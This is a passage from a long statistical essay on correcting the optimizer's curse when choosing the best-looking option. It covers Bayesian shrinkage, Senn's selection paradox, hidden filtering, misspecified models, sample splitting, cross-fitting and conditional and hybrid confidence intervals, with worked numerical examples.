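In practice the agent has to estimate $f$ by fitting a smooth curve to a finite number of estimates. The correction for the winning option depends on the curve's slope at its upper end, where there are few estimates. Polson and colleagues add that a smoothed curve may not correspond to any prior, in which case the corrected estimate is not a posterior mean under any model. For example, a bumpy curve can give a higher estimate a lower corrected value, which is easy to check for and is impossible for a true posterior mean when error variances are equal. Methods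 that estimate the prior itself and then apply Bayes' rule avoid this problem.

The agent also has to decide which options to pool. A drug company might compare minor reformulations with new compounds, and pooling them would shrink the estimates for the best new compounds toward that of the typical reformulation. *Beyond Tweedie's Formula* (2026) extends the method to options with known features, using the density of estimates among options that share those features. It also shows that an error in the slope of $\log f$ changes the corrected value by $\sigma^2$ times as much, so the noisiest estimates need the most accurate slope. Shared errors are also a problem because Efron's version assumes independent estimates, as *Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) points out.

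### A test on repeated experiments

Mudd and colleagues tested shrinkage on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples, so each treatment had a second result to compare with the first. They used a shortcut that, like Tweedie's formula in the example, shrinks extreme estimates less. It sets the prior mean to 0 and replaces the prior variance $\tau^2$ with $(\hat v_i^2 + \tau^2)/4$, so an estimate far from 0 gets a wider prior. If $\tau^2$ and the error variance are both 1, an estimate of 1 shrinks to a third of its size and an estimate of 5 shrinks to 87%.

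At face value, the estimates differed from the repeated results by an average of 1.280 thousandths in absolute terms. Using a single prior variance reduced this difference by 12%, to 1.121, and the shortcut reduced it by 21%, to 1.012. The repeated results also contain errors that no correction could have predicted, so the improvement in estimating the true effects was probably larger. A single prior variance shrank the best results too much, as one would expect if a few changes had unusually large effects.

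The shortcut uses each estimate to set its own prior, so the zero-disappointment proof doesn't apply to it. In simulations, the single normal prior did better when it was exactly right, and the shortcut did better when true effects had more extreme values than the normal prior allowed.

### Unbiased estimates and expected values

One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* asked whether the argument is just a warning not to mistake unbiased estimates for Bayesian expected values. In principle it is, since an agent that had used posterior means from the start would never have suffered from the curse. The warning is still useful because the mistake is natural. The word "unbiased" suggests that a number needs no correction, and most analyses, simulations and search programs produce unbiased estimates. Another reader replied that applying Bayes' rule to each option separately isn't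 enough if the options share information that the separate priors leave out. The hierarchical example is such a case, because the other two options' estimates changed the value of the first.

Choosing the highest of the shrunken estimates does not bring the curse back, although a second objection in the same discussion holds that it should, because shrinkage only produces a new batch of estimates. In the three-option example, the highest posterior mean averages 0.60, compared with a prior mean of 0, but the true value of the chosen option also averages 0.60.

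The harder problem is finding the right numbers to put into the formula. Ben-Haim describes Smith and Winkler's remedy, then asks where the probability distributions would come from. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), an essay about choosing charities, quotes the view that Bayesian adjustments are rare in such analyses and "very difficult to do both formally and reasonably".

The size of the errors can be as hard to establish as the prior. An agent that runs random simulations can measure how much the results vary, but this misses any error in the simulator itself, which affects every run. A fixed evaluation function gives the same value for a position every time, so the agent has to compare its values with those of a much deeper calculation over many positions. Misjudging the size of the errors makes the corrected estimates wrong. In the three-option example, an agent that took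 the error variance to be 0.25 when it was really 1 would expect 0.96 from its choice and still get 0.60.

An organization that keeps records can estimate the weight directly by plotting the outcomes of past projects against their original estimates and fitting a straight line. If the line rises by $0.5 million for each extra $1 million in the estimate, the weight is 0.5. The organization sees outcomes only for the projects it adopted, but under the normal model this doesn't distort the line as long as it chose them based on the estimates alone. If managers also used knowledge that the estimates left out, the adopted projects would tend to be better than their estimates implied, and the line would predict too high an outcome for a new project chosen without such knowledge.

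## When Bayesian correction is enough and when it fails

An agent that uses early results to decide what to examine next will mostly simulate the options that started well. By the zero-disappointment proof, the posterior mean needs no extra correction for this imbalance if the agent's record of simulations is complete and its prior is right, but both conditions are easy to violate.

### Why the choice of computation drops out

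Bayes' rule compares possible true values by their likelihood, which is the probability they give to everything the agent observed. Let $a_t$ be the computation the agent performs at step $t$, $x_t$ its result, and $D_{t-1}$ the record up to that point. The likelihood of the whole record $D$ is then

$$P(D \mid v) = \prod_t P(a_t \mid D_{t-1})\; P(x_t \mid a_t, D_{t-1}, v).$$

The first factor describes how the agent decides where to look. If the agent uses only earlier results to decide, this factor is the same for every possible $v$ and cancels when we compare values of $v$. The decision to stop adds another factor, which cancels under the same condition.

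Suppose an agent simulates a plan three times and gets failure, failure, success. If the plan's true success rate is $v$, the probability of this sequence is $(1-v)^2v$, whether the agent intended to run exactly three simulations or to stop at the first success. If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the posterior mean is therefore 2/5 in both cases. The raw success rate, here 1/3, is an unbiased estimator under the first rule but is biased upward under the second, because bias is an average over all the results the agent might have got. The posterior mean doesn't depend on which rule the agent used, because it is calculated only from the prior and the results the agent did get.

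The cancellation fails if the choice of where to look reflects knowledge that isn't in the record. For example, if an experienced engineer who tends to name good plans tells the agent which plan to simulate first, her choice is evidence and the agent has to include it.

### Dawid's paradox and Senn's reply

In 1994 the statistician Philip Dawid applied this to options that someone picks because they look good. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes his conclusion that "the posterior distribution of any quantity is the same" whether someone chose that quantity in advance or after seeing the data. This conclusion becomes uncomfortable when the prior is very wide, because the posterior mean is then almost equal to the raw estimate. A statistician who judges methods by their results over repeated samples would say that the highest estimate is too high, while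 a Bayesian would arrive at practically the same number and say it needs no adjustment.

Dawid thought that Bayes' rule was sound and that the usual priors caused the problem. *Bayesian Selective Inference* (2020) explains that someone who already believes the true value is large has no reason to adjust for selection. A very wide prior amounts to such a belief, because it implies that the options' true values are so far apart that errors rarely determine which one looks best.

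Senn considered a laboratory that tests ten drugs and picks the one with the best result. He gave the drugs' true effects independent normal priors with variance 1, and the errors variance 4, so the posterior mean is a fifth of the estimate. In a simulation, he plotted true effects against estimates for 500 drugs picked at random and 500 that each had the best result in a group of ten. The slopes of the two fitted lines were 0.19 and 0.20. The top drugs had higher estimates, but among drugs with the same estimate, the way Senn had picked them made no difference to their expected true effect.

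Senn explains that the other nine noisy results add nothing because a prior with a known mean, variance and shape carries as much information as error-free measurements of an enormous number of drugs. In *Dawid's Selection Paradox*, Senn (2013) drew true values from such a prior, and even 1,000 of them gave only a fair picture of its shape. A prior can therefore be vague about each drug and still be "infinitely informative" about itself, as Senn (2012) puts it in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*.

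His alternative is a hierarchical prior, in which the drugs belong to one chemical family whose average effect is unknown. The prior variance of 1 then has two parts, one for differences within the family and one for uncertainty about the family's average. Suppose the error variance is 0.5, the top estimate is 3 and the others average 1. Senn's formula gives these posterior means for the top drug:

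| Share of prior variance within the family | 2 drugs | 5 drugs | 100 drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.60 | 1.27 | 1.01 |
| 0.25 | 1.89 | 1.78 | 1.67 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.03 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

With only one drug, the answer would be 2.00 in every row, however the variance divides. Once the laboratory tests a second drug, the division can cut the answer by up to half. Senn calls this dependence on the prior disturbing. With many drugs, the spread of the estimates gives some idea of which row is right, but with two or three it gives very little.

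Even in the hierarchical model, it doesn't matter that 3 was the highest estimate. The formula would give the same answer if some of the other estimates had been higher than 3, as long as their average was the same. Testing more drugs can also raise the answer, as in the fourth row, because the other drugs did better than the prior mean of 0.

### What the agent has to remember

An agent with limited memory can forget some details of its simulated plans without harm. It needs to keep the number of successes and the number of simulations, which are enough to calculate the posterior mean, but it can forget the order of the results and why it ran each simulation.

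The agent that simulates each plan until the first success gets raw success rates averaging about 0.64 for plans worth 0.50. It can correct this bias exactly if it knows how many simulations each plan took. If it has stored only the rates and treats each one as the result of ten simulations, its corrected estimates average 0.62, so almost all the bias remains.

Bayesian correction can also fail when an agent forgets the losing options. Suppose Senn's ten drugs come from one family, half the prior variance in drug effects is within the family, and the error variance is 4. An agent that keeps only the top estimate and shrinks it to a fifth of its value expects an effect of 0.65 on average, but the drug's true effect averages 0.36. The agent needed the other nine estimates to tell whether the top one was high because the whole family was doing well or because of luck.

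A subtler problem arises when another component filters the options before the agent sees them. Suppose a proposal generator reports that a plan succeeded in four simulations out of four. With a uniform prior on the plan's success rate, Bayes' rule gives a posterior mean of 0.83. This is right if the generator tried a new plan each time until one scored four out of four. But if it had only one plan and repeated the set of four simulations until all four succeeded, the posterior mean should stay at 0.50, because any plan with some chance of success would eventually produce the same report.

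Yekutieli (2008), in *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters*, treats such cases as problems of truncated data, in which the results that failed the filter are missing. If the true value stays fixed while the results vary, the agent has to divide the likelihood by the probability of passing the filter. *Inferactive data analysis* (2017) gives the adjusted posterior in this form:

$$P(v \mid x, \text{passed}) \;\propto\; P(v)\,\frac{P(x \mid v)}{P(\text{passed} \mid v)}.$$

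For the repeated plan, the numerator and denominator of the fraction are both $v^4$, so they cancel and leave only the prior. If the generator had reported how many rounds it ran, the agent could have conditioned on the failures directly, without the adjustment.

Yekutieli also shows that the posterior must be adjusted for selection when the prior is non-informative, meaning chosen to express ignorance. The argument against adjusting depends on drawing a new true value from the prior each time, and a non-informative prior doesn't describe any real population of options to draw from.

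Hidden selection can also make an agent too pessimistic. Suppose the generator tries each plan once and passes on only those that succeed, without reporting the trial. If the agent then sees three successes in four simulations of a plan, it calculates a posterior mean success rate of 0.67, but the average success rate of such plans is 0.71.

### When the prior is wrong

In the three-option example with prior and error variances of 1, the chosen option is worth 0.60 on average. The table shows the value an agent expects if it has the right prior mean but assumes the wrong variance.

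| Assumed prior variance | Weight on the estimate | Expected value of the choice | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.24 | −0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.40 | −0.20 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.80 | +0.20 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.36 |
| No correction | 1.00 | 1.20 | +0.60 |

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* argues that people generally assume priors that are too wide, which would put a typical agent in the lower half of the table.

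A wrong prior variance matters more when there are more options. It causes no average error for an option named in advance, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. But an agent that assumes a variance of 4 overestimates its top choice by an average of 0.36 when it chooses from three options, 0.65 from ten and 1.06 from a hundred. Dawid, commenting on Senn's 2013 article, wrote more generally that selection can leave the sensitivity to the prior "enormously inflated". By contrast, setting the prior mean 1 too high makes every posterior mean in this example 0.5 too high, however many options there are.

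An agent can sometimes detect a bad prior by checking whether its estimates look like those the prior would produce. If the agent assumes a prior variance of 4 and an error variance of 1, its estimates should have a variance of 5, but here their true variance is 2. With twenty options, a sample variance of 2 or less would occur only about 1% of the time if the assumed variances were right. With three options, it would occur about a third of the time, so the check is almost useless. The check also tests only the sum of the two variances, so an agent that overestimates the prior variance and underestimates the error variance by the same amount will pass.

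Hybrid shrinkage, the shortcut that Mudd and colleagues tested at Meta, guards against bad priors. They prove that its correction approaches zero as the estimate grows. If both variances are 1, it never moves an estimate by more than 0.89. Suppose the prior mean is 0 but the options are really worth about 10. A fixed normal prior would cut an estimate of 10 to 5, whereas hybrid shrinkage would cut it only to 9.6.

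In simulations, hybrid shrinkage beat the uncorrected estimates whether the prior had the wrong mean or allowed too few extreme values. The fixed prior did worse than no correction when extreme values were common enough. In another test, a product change had to do well on two measures to launch, but the analysis included only one. As the correlation between the measures rose, the fixed prior shrank the estimates too far. Hybrid shrinkage had less bias there but a larger mean squared error.

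Because of this protection, hybrid shrinkage corrects too little when the extreme estimates really are mostly noise. With a hundred options and both variances equal to 1, the highest estimate is 1.77 too high on average. Hybrid shrinkage lowers it by only about 0.80, while the correct normal prior would remove the whole error. Meta's repeated experiments also provide more evidence about accuracy than about intervals. In the first version of their work, from November 2025, Mudd and colleagues reported that the 90% intervals had 92% coverage without correction and 91% with either kind of shrinkage.

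### A model that is wrong in the same place every time

So far the errors have been random noise, but an agent's model may also be systematically wrong about some options. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that such a model can lead its users to expect large gains where none exist, even if it predicts well and they split their data.

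Their simplest example has a single treatment $t$ between 0 and 1, which one can think of as a dose. The true outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at $t = 0$ to a peak of $y_{\max}$ at $t = t_0$, then falls in a straight line to 0 at $t = 1$. The analyst has unlimited, noise-free data on doses spread evenly over the range, but fits a straight line through the origin, $\beta t$. The least-squares slope is

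$$\hat\beta = \frac{E[t\,f(t)]}{E[t^2]} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/6}{1/3} = \frac{(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}}{2},$$

where $f(t)$ is the true outcome. The fitted line rises all the way, so the model recommends $t = 1$ and promises an outcome of $(1+t_0)\,y_{\max}/2$. The true outcome there is 0.

If the peak is 100 and lies at $t_0 = 0.99$, the model predicts an outcome of 99.5 at the chosen dose. Past doses gave an average outcome of 50, so the analyst expects to roughly double it but gets zero. Yet the model explains 96% of the variance in past outcomes, and its average error over all doses is only −0.25. Nearly all its serious errors lie in the last hundredth of the range, and choosing the dose with the highest prediction leads the analyst there.

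Using one part of the data to choose the dose and another to evaluate it doesn't help here, because both parts produce the same line. Bayesian updating doesn't help either if the prior allows only straight lines through the origin. More data would make the agent more certain of the 99.5.

Bastani and colleagues' second example uses a model that is flexible enough to contain the truth. People can go to place A or B, and each person has a characteristic $x$ that averages zero. The outcome is $bx$ in both places, so it doesn't matter who goes where. But almost everyone in the data went to B, so there is little evidence about whether $x$ has the same effect in A. Ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to avoid overfitting, splits the effect equally between a coefficient on $x$ that applies in both places and one that applies only in B. It therefore predicts $bx$ in B but only $bx/2$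 in A.

For people with negative $x$, place A now appears to halve their losses. The model assigns them to A and predicts an average gain of $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.20b$, when the true gain is zero. A second, independent sample leads to the same error because ridge regression divides the effect in the same way. In this construction, placements in A become rarer as the data grow. If their share stayed fixed, enough data would remove the error. The ridge estimate is also the posterior mean under a normal prior centered on zero for each coefficient, so this is another case of a prior that doesn't fit the truth.

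To see whether this could happen in practice, Bastani and colleagues simulated the placement of refugees in 43 American locations. Two earlier studies had reported that algorithms could raise refugees' employment by 22–75%. In the simulation, each person's chance of finding work depended on the person and on the location, but not on the match between them, so with every location full, no assignment could raise expected employment. The researchers trained prediction models on 33,000 simulated refugees, then used the models both to place 1,000 more and to predict the resulting employment. One earlier study's method, based on gradient-boosted trees, predicted a gain of around 60%. Two other kinds of model predicted smaller gains, which were also spurious.

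Retraining the models on resampled versions of the data removed most of the bias for one type of random forest, reduced it for the boosted trees, and left at least as much for a regression model. Resampled data overlap with the original data, so this doesn't test evaluation on separate data. The claim that splitting the data fails therefore rests mainly on the two constructed examples.

If past placements were random with known probabilities, the analyst can instead get an unbiased estimate by counting only the refugees whose proposed location matches their actual one, and giving more weight to the unlikely matches. With 43 equally common locations, only about 23 refugees in 1,000 would match, so the estimate is very noisy. Bastani and colleagues consider this the most dangerous situation, with enough data to build a convincing model but too little to refute it.

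They also reviewed *Management Science* papers from 2015 to 2024 that estimated a model, used it to improve a decision and reported the gain. Of the 55 they found, 53 measured the gain with a model, and 35 of those used the same model used to make the decision. Twenty-five defended the result by citing the model's accuracy, but the examples show that accuracy is not enough. The reported gains could still be real, as Bastani and colleagues say explicitly about refugee placement. They note that the team behind one of the two studies has since produced estimates that support its gains without relying on a model.

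### When no prior seems defensible

Bayesian correction depends on there being a right prior to find. Christian Smith, a former analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell, doubts that there always is one. In *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (Coverage Critic, 2019), he accepts that the correction may work very well for an organization with many past estimates and measured outcomes. But most charitable programs have no such record, and some causes are entirely new.

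He borrows the term "wrong-way reduction" from David Chapman for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something nobody has. He thinks *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* makes this mistake when it presents the Bayesian solution as straightforward, because the solution requires a prior that nobody has. Assuming that all outcomes are equally likely doesn't supply one because, he writes, ignorance "is not a probability distribution".

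Christian Smith's examples range from a coin toss, where long experience supports the 50% estimate, to an atheist who puts the chance of an all-powerful god at 2%. Other atheists might say 10% or 0.001%, and none could easily defend their number. When Smith estimates the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in his lifetime, he first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000. If an agent compares many options using estimates this rough, the top option may rank first because of a careless guess.

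GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky suggested using intuition as the prior, because a formal calculation leaves out too much of what people know. Christian Smith agrees that intuitions deserve weight but denies that this is Bayesian. He argues that anyone who can describe a prior can do the calculation, and that weighing intuitions without being able to describe a prior is just critical thinking. He offers no formula, but recommends distrusting models outside the range where people have tested them, favoring options that look good under several models, and choosing projects whose results will show whether the models work.

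Christian Smith quotes one reply, from Nate Soares, that an agent has to turn its uncertainty into probabilities in order to act. Smith rejects this, but an agent that must state what it expects from an option can't avoid the issue entirely, because leaving the estimate uncorrected gives the same number as using an infinitely wide prior. In the three-option example, any positive guess at the prior variance, even one close to zero, produces a smaller average error than no correction. But if the estimates are very accurate, a prior that is much too narrow is worse than no correction.

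His advice to consult several models is sensible, but picking the option that looks good under the most models still introduces selection bias. Suppose ten equally good options each have an even chance of looking good under each of five independent models. On average, a given option looks good under 2.5 models, while the best-looking option looks good under about 4.1. The agent still has to discount the winner's score, and to choose the size of the discount it needs some idea of how often mediocre options score well. Models that share assumptions are even less reassuring, because they can all overrate an option through the same error.

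An agent that can't justify a single prior can try a range of them. Suppose its best-looking option has an estimate of 3, the prior mean is 0 and the error variance is 1. Prior variances from 0.25 to 4 give posterior means from 0.6 to 2.4. If the alternative is a safe option worth 0.5, the uncertain option is better under every prior in the range, so the agent doesn't need to choose among them. If the safe option is worth 1.5, the choice depends on the prior, and the agent needs more evidence, such as a new test of the option or a record of how accurate similar estimates have been.

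## Sample splitting and inference after selection

An agent that can't defend any prior can still test its chosen option again and value it by the new results alone. Sample splitting gives the same protection within a fixed budget by keeping part of the evidence out of the choice:

1. Divide the simulations of each option at random into two halves, A and B.
2. Choose the option $c$ with the highest average in half A.
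3. Value that option at its average in half B, and ignore its results in half A.

Write $\hat v_i^A$ and $\hat v_i^B$ for option $i$'s two averages. Once the results in A are fixed, the choice $c$ is fixed too, and the errors in B are independent of it. Therefore

$$E[\hat v_c^B \mid A] = v_c.$$

This holds for every possible set of results in A, so it also holds on average. The argument doesn't require a prior or a normal distribution. The agent can use half A in any way, including dropping options early or stopping on good news, as long as the results in B don't influence how many results B contains.

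An agent that is still planning its simulations can use all of half B on the option it chooses. In the earlier example with five plans worth 0.6 each, four simulations per plan made the winner look 0.27 too good. The agent could instead simulate each plan twice, choose one, and run the remaining ten simulations on that plan. An estimate from those ten alone would be unbiased, with a standard deviation of 0.15.

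Splitting works only if B contains new errors, so it can't correct a fixed evaluation function or a systematically wrong model like the straight line fitted to doses.

### What the agent gives up

The agent chooses with half its evidence, so it chooses worse. Berman and colleagues give a formula for two options whose true values are $\Delta$ apart. If the difference between the two estimates has standard deviation $s$, the expected regret is

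$$\Delta\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Delta}{s}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Halving the data multiplies $s$ by $\sqrt2$. Suppose the gap is 1 and each estimate would have an error of standard deviation 1 if the agent used all its data. The chance of taking the worse option rises from 24% to 31%, and the value estimate for the chosen option has a standard deviation of 1.41.

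The loss from splitting can be large in practice. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2024) develops alternatives to splitting for choices of this kind and applies them to JOBSTART, a trial of job training for high-school dropouts at 13 American sites. In simulations based on the trial's results, using half the data to choose a site, instead of all of it, lowers the average benefit of the chosen program by over 25%.

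### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitting recovers some of the wasted evidence. The agent chooses an option with A and estimates its value with B, then repeats this with A and B swapped, and averages the two estimates. Each estimate is unbiased for the option it refers to, but the two choices may differ. In the example with a gap of 1, they differ about 43% of the time, and the average is then not an estimate of either option's value.

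An agent could choose the option that looks best in all the data and use cross-fitting only to estimate its value. This estimate is slightly too low on average, because choosing with half the data identifies good options less reliably than choosing with all of it. With a gap of 1, the cross-fitted estimate is 0.07 too low on average, while the face value is 0.44 too high.

The cross-fitted value is unbiased only when averaged over the cases where the halves agree and those where they disagree. When the same option does better in both halves, the cross-fitted value is the average of that option's results in A and B, which is its face value, so cross-fitting corrects nothing. When the halves disagree, each option gets its value from the half in which it did worse, and that value tends to be too low. If the two options are equally good, the cross-fitted value is 0.80 too high on average when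 the halves agree and 0.80 too low when they disagree. An agent that can see whether the halves agree should not treat the value as unbiased.

For the same reason, the two values that cross-fitting averages are not independent. A lucky run for one option in half A makes A's data favor that option, and also raises the option's estimated value if B's data favor it too. Berman and colleagues show that the correlation is $1/\pi$, or about 0.32, at an exact tie. The usual formula assumes no correlation, so its standard error is about 13% too small in that case.

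Cross-validation extends the idea to more than two parts. The agent chooses using all parts but one, values the choice with the part left out, and repeats this for each part. The resulting estimate can still be too pessimistic. In an example from Iyengar, Lam and Wang's *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023), with a portfolio of 40 assets and 100 observations, five-part cross-validation overestimated the expected cost, while the uncorrected estimate was too low. Leaving out one observation at a time nearly removes the pessimism but requires solving the optimization 100 times. Their own method uses a formula to approximate the bias and subtracts it. This requires only one optimization, but the agent must know the mathematical form of its decision rule.

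### The winner's estimate, given that it won

Conditional inference uses all the evidence both to choose an option and to estimate its value. It then corrects the chosen option's estimate based on how that estimate would be distributed across the cases in which the option is chosen.

Suppose option 1 beats option 2, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. Hold the runner-up's estimate fixed at $r$. Option 1 wins only if its own estimate is above $r$, so the part of its bell curve below $r$ drops out and the rest scales up to a total probability of 1. For any $x$ above $r$,

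$$P(\hat v_1 \le x \mid \hat v_1 > r) = \frac{\Phi(x - v_1) - \Phi(r - v_1)}{1 - \Phi(r - v_1)}.$$

The only unknown is $v_1$, so the agent can search for the value of $v_1$ at which its actual estimate would be the median of this truncated distribution. The result is a "median-unbiased" estimate of $v_1$, meaning it is too high half the time and too low half the time.

The same formula gives a 95% confidence interval, a range that contains the true value in 95% of repetitions. The interval includes every $v_1$ for which the agent's estimate would lie between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles. The table shows the results relative to the winner's face value; on this scale, an uncorrected interval would run from −1.96 to +1.96.

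| Winner's lead over the runner-up | Median-unbiased estimate | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.00 | −2.0 to +2.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | −0.31 | −3.9 to +1.9 | 5.9 |
| 0.5 | −1.07 | −7.5 to +1.8 | 9.3 |
| 0.1 | −6.84 | −36.9 to +1.0 | 38.0 |

A clear winner needs almost no correction, but a narrow winner has a very wide interval. If option 1 were far worse than $r$, it would rarely win, and when it did its estimate would be barely above $r$. A narrow win is therefore what we would expect to see when a very bad option wins, so the interval can't exclude very low values. With estimates of 5.1 and 5.0, the median-unbiased value of the winner is −1.7, which few people would accept as a forecast.

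For a small lead $g$, the width is about $3.7/g$. All leads close to zero are about equally likely, and the average of $1/g$ over a range that starts at zero is infinite. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) cites a general proof by Kivaranovic and Leeb that these intervals have infinite expected length.

### Two kinds of guarantee

Conditional intervals are attractive because, for each option that might win, they contain its true value in 95% of the cases where it wins. Many other methods guarantee that rate only when averaged over all cases.

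Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated one option worth 4 and several worth 0, with errors of standard deviation 1, and calculated 90% intervals for the winner. The Bonferroni correction widens every interval enough to cover all the options at once.

| Share of intervals that contain the winner's true value | Uncorrected | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| All runs | 85.2% | 98.3% |
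| Runs in which the best option won | 93.6% | 100% |
| Runs in which another option won | 0% | 81.1% |

The Bonferroni intervals cover the true value more often than required overall, but less often than required when the agent has chosen badly. Neufeld and colleagues argue for the conditional guarantee because an agent without it tends to be overconfident about its worst choices. They concede that the guarantee can be so strict that the data support almost no conclusion.

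### Hybrid intervals

Andrews and colleagues combine the two approaches. Their hybrid method starts with a wide interval that covers all the options at once, say with 99.5% probability. It then applies the truncated distribution with the added condition that the winner's true value lies inside this interval, and adjusts the percentiles so that the total error stays at 5%.

With two options, the wide interval extends about 3.02 standard deviations each way, so the hybrid interval can't extend further. At a lead of 0.1, the hybrid interval runs from −3.0 to +1.1, a width of 4.1 compared with 38. However, the guarantee holds only on average over possible winners, as *Infer-and-widen, or not?* (2024) points out. The hybrid's median-unbiased estimate also still corrects narrow winners sharply downward. With original estimates of 5.1 and 5.0, the corrected estimate for the winner is about 2.2.

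Andrews and colleagues recommend the hybrid unless the conditional guarantee is specifically needed. Their data on American neighborhoods show why. In each of 50 urban areas, they picked the neighborhoods where children from poor families seemed to do best as adults and compared them with the neighborhoods where families with housing vouchers lived.

| Method | Average estimated gain in adult income rank (percentile points) | Average interval width |
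|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 12.25 | 1.13 |
| Hybrid | 10.27 | 3.58 |
| Conditional | 8.19 | 21.46 |

The corrections lower the estimated gain but leave most of it intact. Andrews and colleagues also tried empirical Bayes with a normal prior, a common choice for such data. In their simulations, the share of the empirical Bayes intervals that contained the true value ranged from 1% to over 80% across the urban areas, and tended to be lower where the normal prior fitted worse.

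Selection doesn't always explain a disappointing follow-up, as JOBSTART shows. The San Jose site raised earnings by more than $6,500 per person over two years, while the other 12 sites had small effects that could have been chance. When the government copied the San Jose program at 12 new sites, participants earned $1,135 less than the control group. Simulations based on the original data suggested that the winning site's effect would be overestimated about 85% of the time. But San Jose stood out so clearly that the conditional and hybrid corrections barely changed its estimate. Andrews and colleagues conclude that the winner's curse alone can't explain the failure, and that the program probably worked differently elsewhere.

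### Data carving and randomized choice

Fithian, Sun and Taylor proposed a compromise between splitting and conditional inference, called data carving, in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection* (2014). The agent chooses with half A, as in splitting, but estimates the chosen option's value with all the data. To avoid bias, it conditions on that option having won in half A. *Bootstrap inference after using multiple queries for model selection* (2016) explains that splitting in effect conditions on everything in half A, and so gets no further use from it.

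How much information half A retains about the chosen option's true value depends on how easily the option won. If the errors are normal and the runner-up's estimate in half A equals that true value, half A retains about 36% of its original information. If the runner-up's estimate is two standard deviations lower, it retains 89%. Carving also avoids the huge intervals of conditional inference, because half B always provides an untruncated estimate. *A Selective Approach to Internal Inference* (2015) reports that carving often makes sample splitting "inadmissible", meaning that some other method is never worse and sometimes better. That result applies to the valuation, and the choice itself still uses only half the data.

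Bakshi, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity*, let the agent choose with all the data but add a little randomness. It takes each option with a probability proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\hat v_i}{\tau S}\right),$$

where $S$ measures the spread of the estimates and $\tau$ sets the amount of randomness. If $\tau$ is at most $q/\ln K$, the estimate of the option it takes is on average no more than $q$ spreads below the highest estimate. With ten options and $q = 0.1$, this gives a $\tau$ of about 0.04.

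With the method of Bakshi and colleagues, the winning option could still have won with a slightly lower estimate, so there is no sharp cutoff and a narrow win is weaker evidence that the option is bad. In a test with normal data, the usual conditional intervals were almost six times as long as theirs. Their method also chose nearly as well as taking the highest estimate, and much better than sample splitting.

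### Counting only the serious competitors

Zrnic and Fithian start from intervals that cover every option at once, and narrow them when few options had a realistic chance of winning. A 95% Bonferroni interval extends 2.24 standard deviations each way for two options and 3.48 for a hundred. If 98 of the hundred are far behind, there is little reason to widen the interval to account for all of them. Their method, the zoom correction, allows large errors for clearly inferior options, since these errors wouldn't make them win, and reserves nearly all of the permitted 5% chance of error for the close competitors. If one option is far ahead of the others, the interval approaches the uncorrected one.

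The zoom correction also works when nobody knows how the errors are correlated. Conditional and hybrid intervals require those correlations, which are hard to work out when, for example, all the candidates answer the same test questions. Zrnic and Fithian applied the zoom correction to rankings of language models on Chatbot Arena, where users compare two anonymous answers. When models were ranked by win rate, a standard correction left nine that might be the best, and the zoom correction left six.

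The zoom correction's guarantee holds only on average over possible winners. Bakshi and colleagues found that the correction fell short in their test when they looked separately at cases where a particular option won. When the errors are normal with known correlations, Zrnic and Fithian consider the hybrid method typically more precise and suggest using the zoom correction as its first step.

### A comparison of the corrections

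Berman and colleagues compared nine kinds of correction and the uncorrected estimate in simulated experiments with two options. They varied the total number of observations from 20 to 100 and the gap between the options from 0 to 1 standard deviation of a single observation, with 20,000 runs per setting. They scored the methods on seven targets: regret, plus the bias, mean squared error and coverage of 95% intervals, each measured against both the chosen option's value and the best option's value.

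No method did best on everything. For bias and regret, their recommendations are:

| Gap between the options | Lowest bias, chosen option's value | Lowest bias, best option's value | Lowest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cross-fitting | Cross-fitting | No difference |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Cross-fitting | Bootstrap | Uncorrected |
| 0.8 | Uncorrected | Uncorrected | Uncorrected |

The bootstrap here resamples the data many times, measures how much the winner's estimate exceeds its value in the original data, and subtracts that amount. For coverage, Berman and colleagues recommend splitting when the options are equal and uncorrected intervals when they differ greatly. In between, they prefer the hybrid or their own method, which widens the interval if the options are nearly tied. Their method was also safer when each result was a success or a failure, because splitting and the hybrid then fell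 short of 95% coverage in small samples.

The uncorrected estimate has the lowest regret because regret depends only on which option the agent takes, and the agent uses all its data to choose. With 20 observations per option and a gap of 0.5, such an agent takes the worse option about 6% of the time. An agent that chooses with half the data does so 13% of the time, and its regret more than doubles. The bootstrap doesn't change the choice, so it has the same regret as no correction. An agent can therefore use all its data to choose and correct only the estimate it reports.

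The comparison is a weak test of shrinkage, because the Bayesian method had to estimate its prior from only two options. Berman and colleagues also matched their simulation to experiments on Optimizely, a platform for testing websites, using two to ten options and assuming that 82% of changes had no effect. Cross-fitting still had the lowest bias with few options, but shrinkage and the bootstrap became more competitive as the number of options grew. The uncorrected estimate again had the lowest regret throughout.

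### Using the held-out evidence more than once

Sample splitting protects the agent only if it looks at half B once. If it checks its choice against half B, finds the result disappointing, and tries the next option, half B has become part of the selection. If the agent tests ten equally good options this way and keeps the one that scores best on B, its estimate is again 1.54 standard deviations too high.

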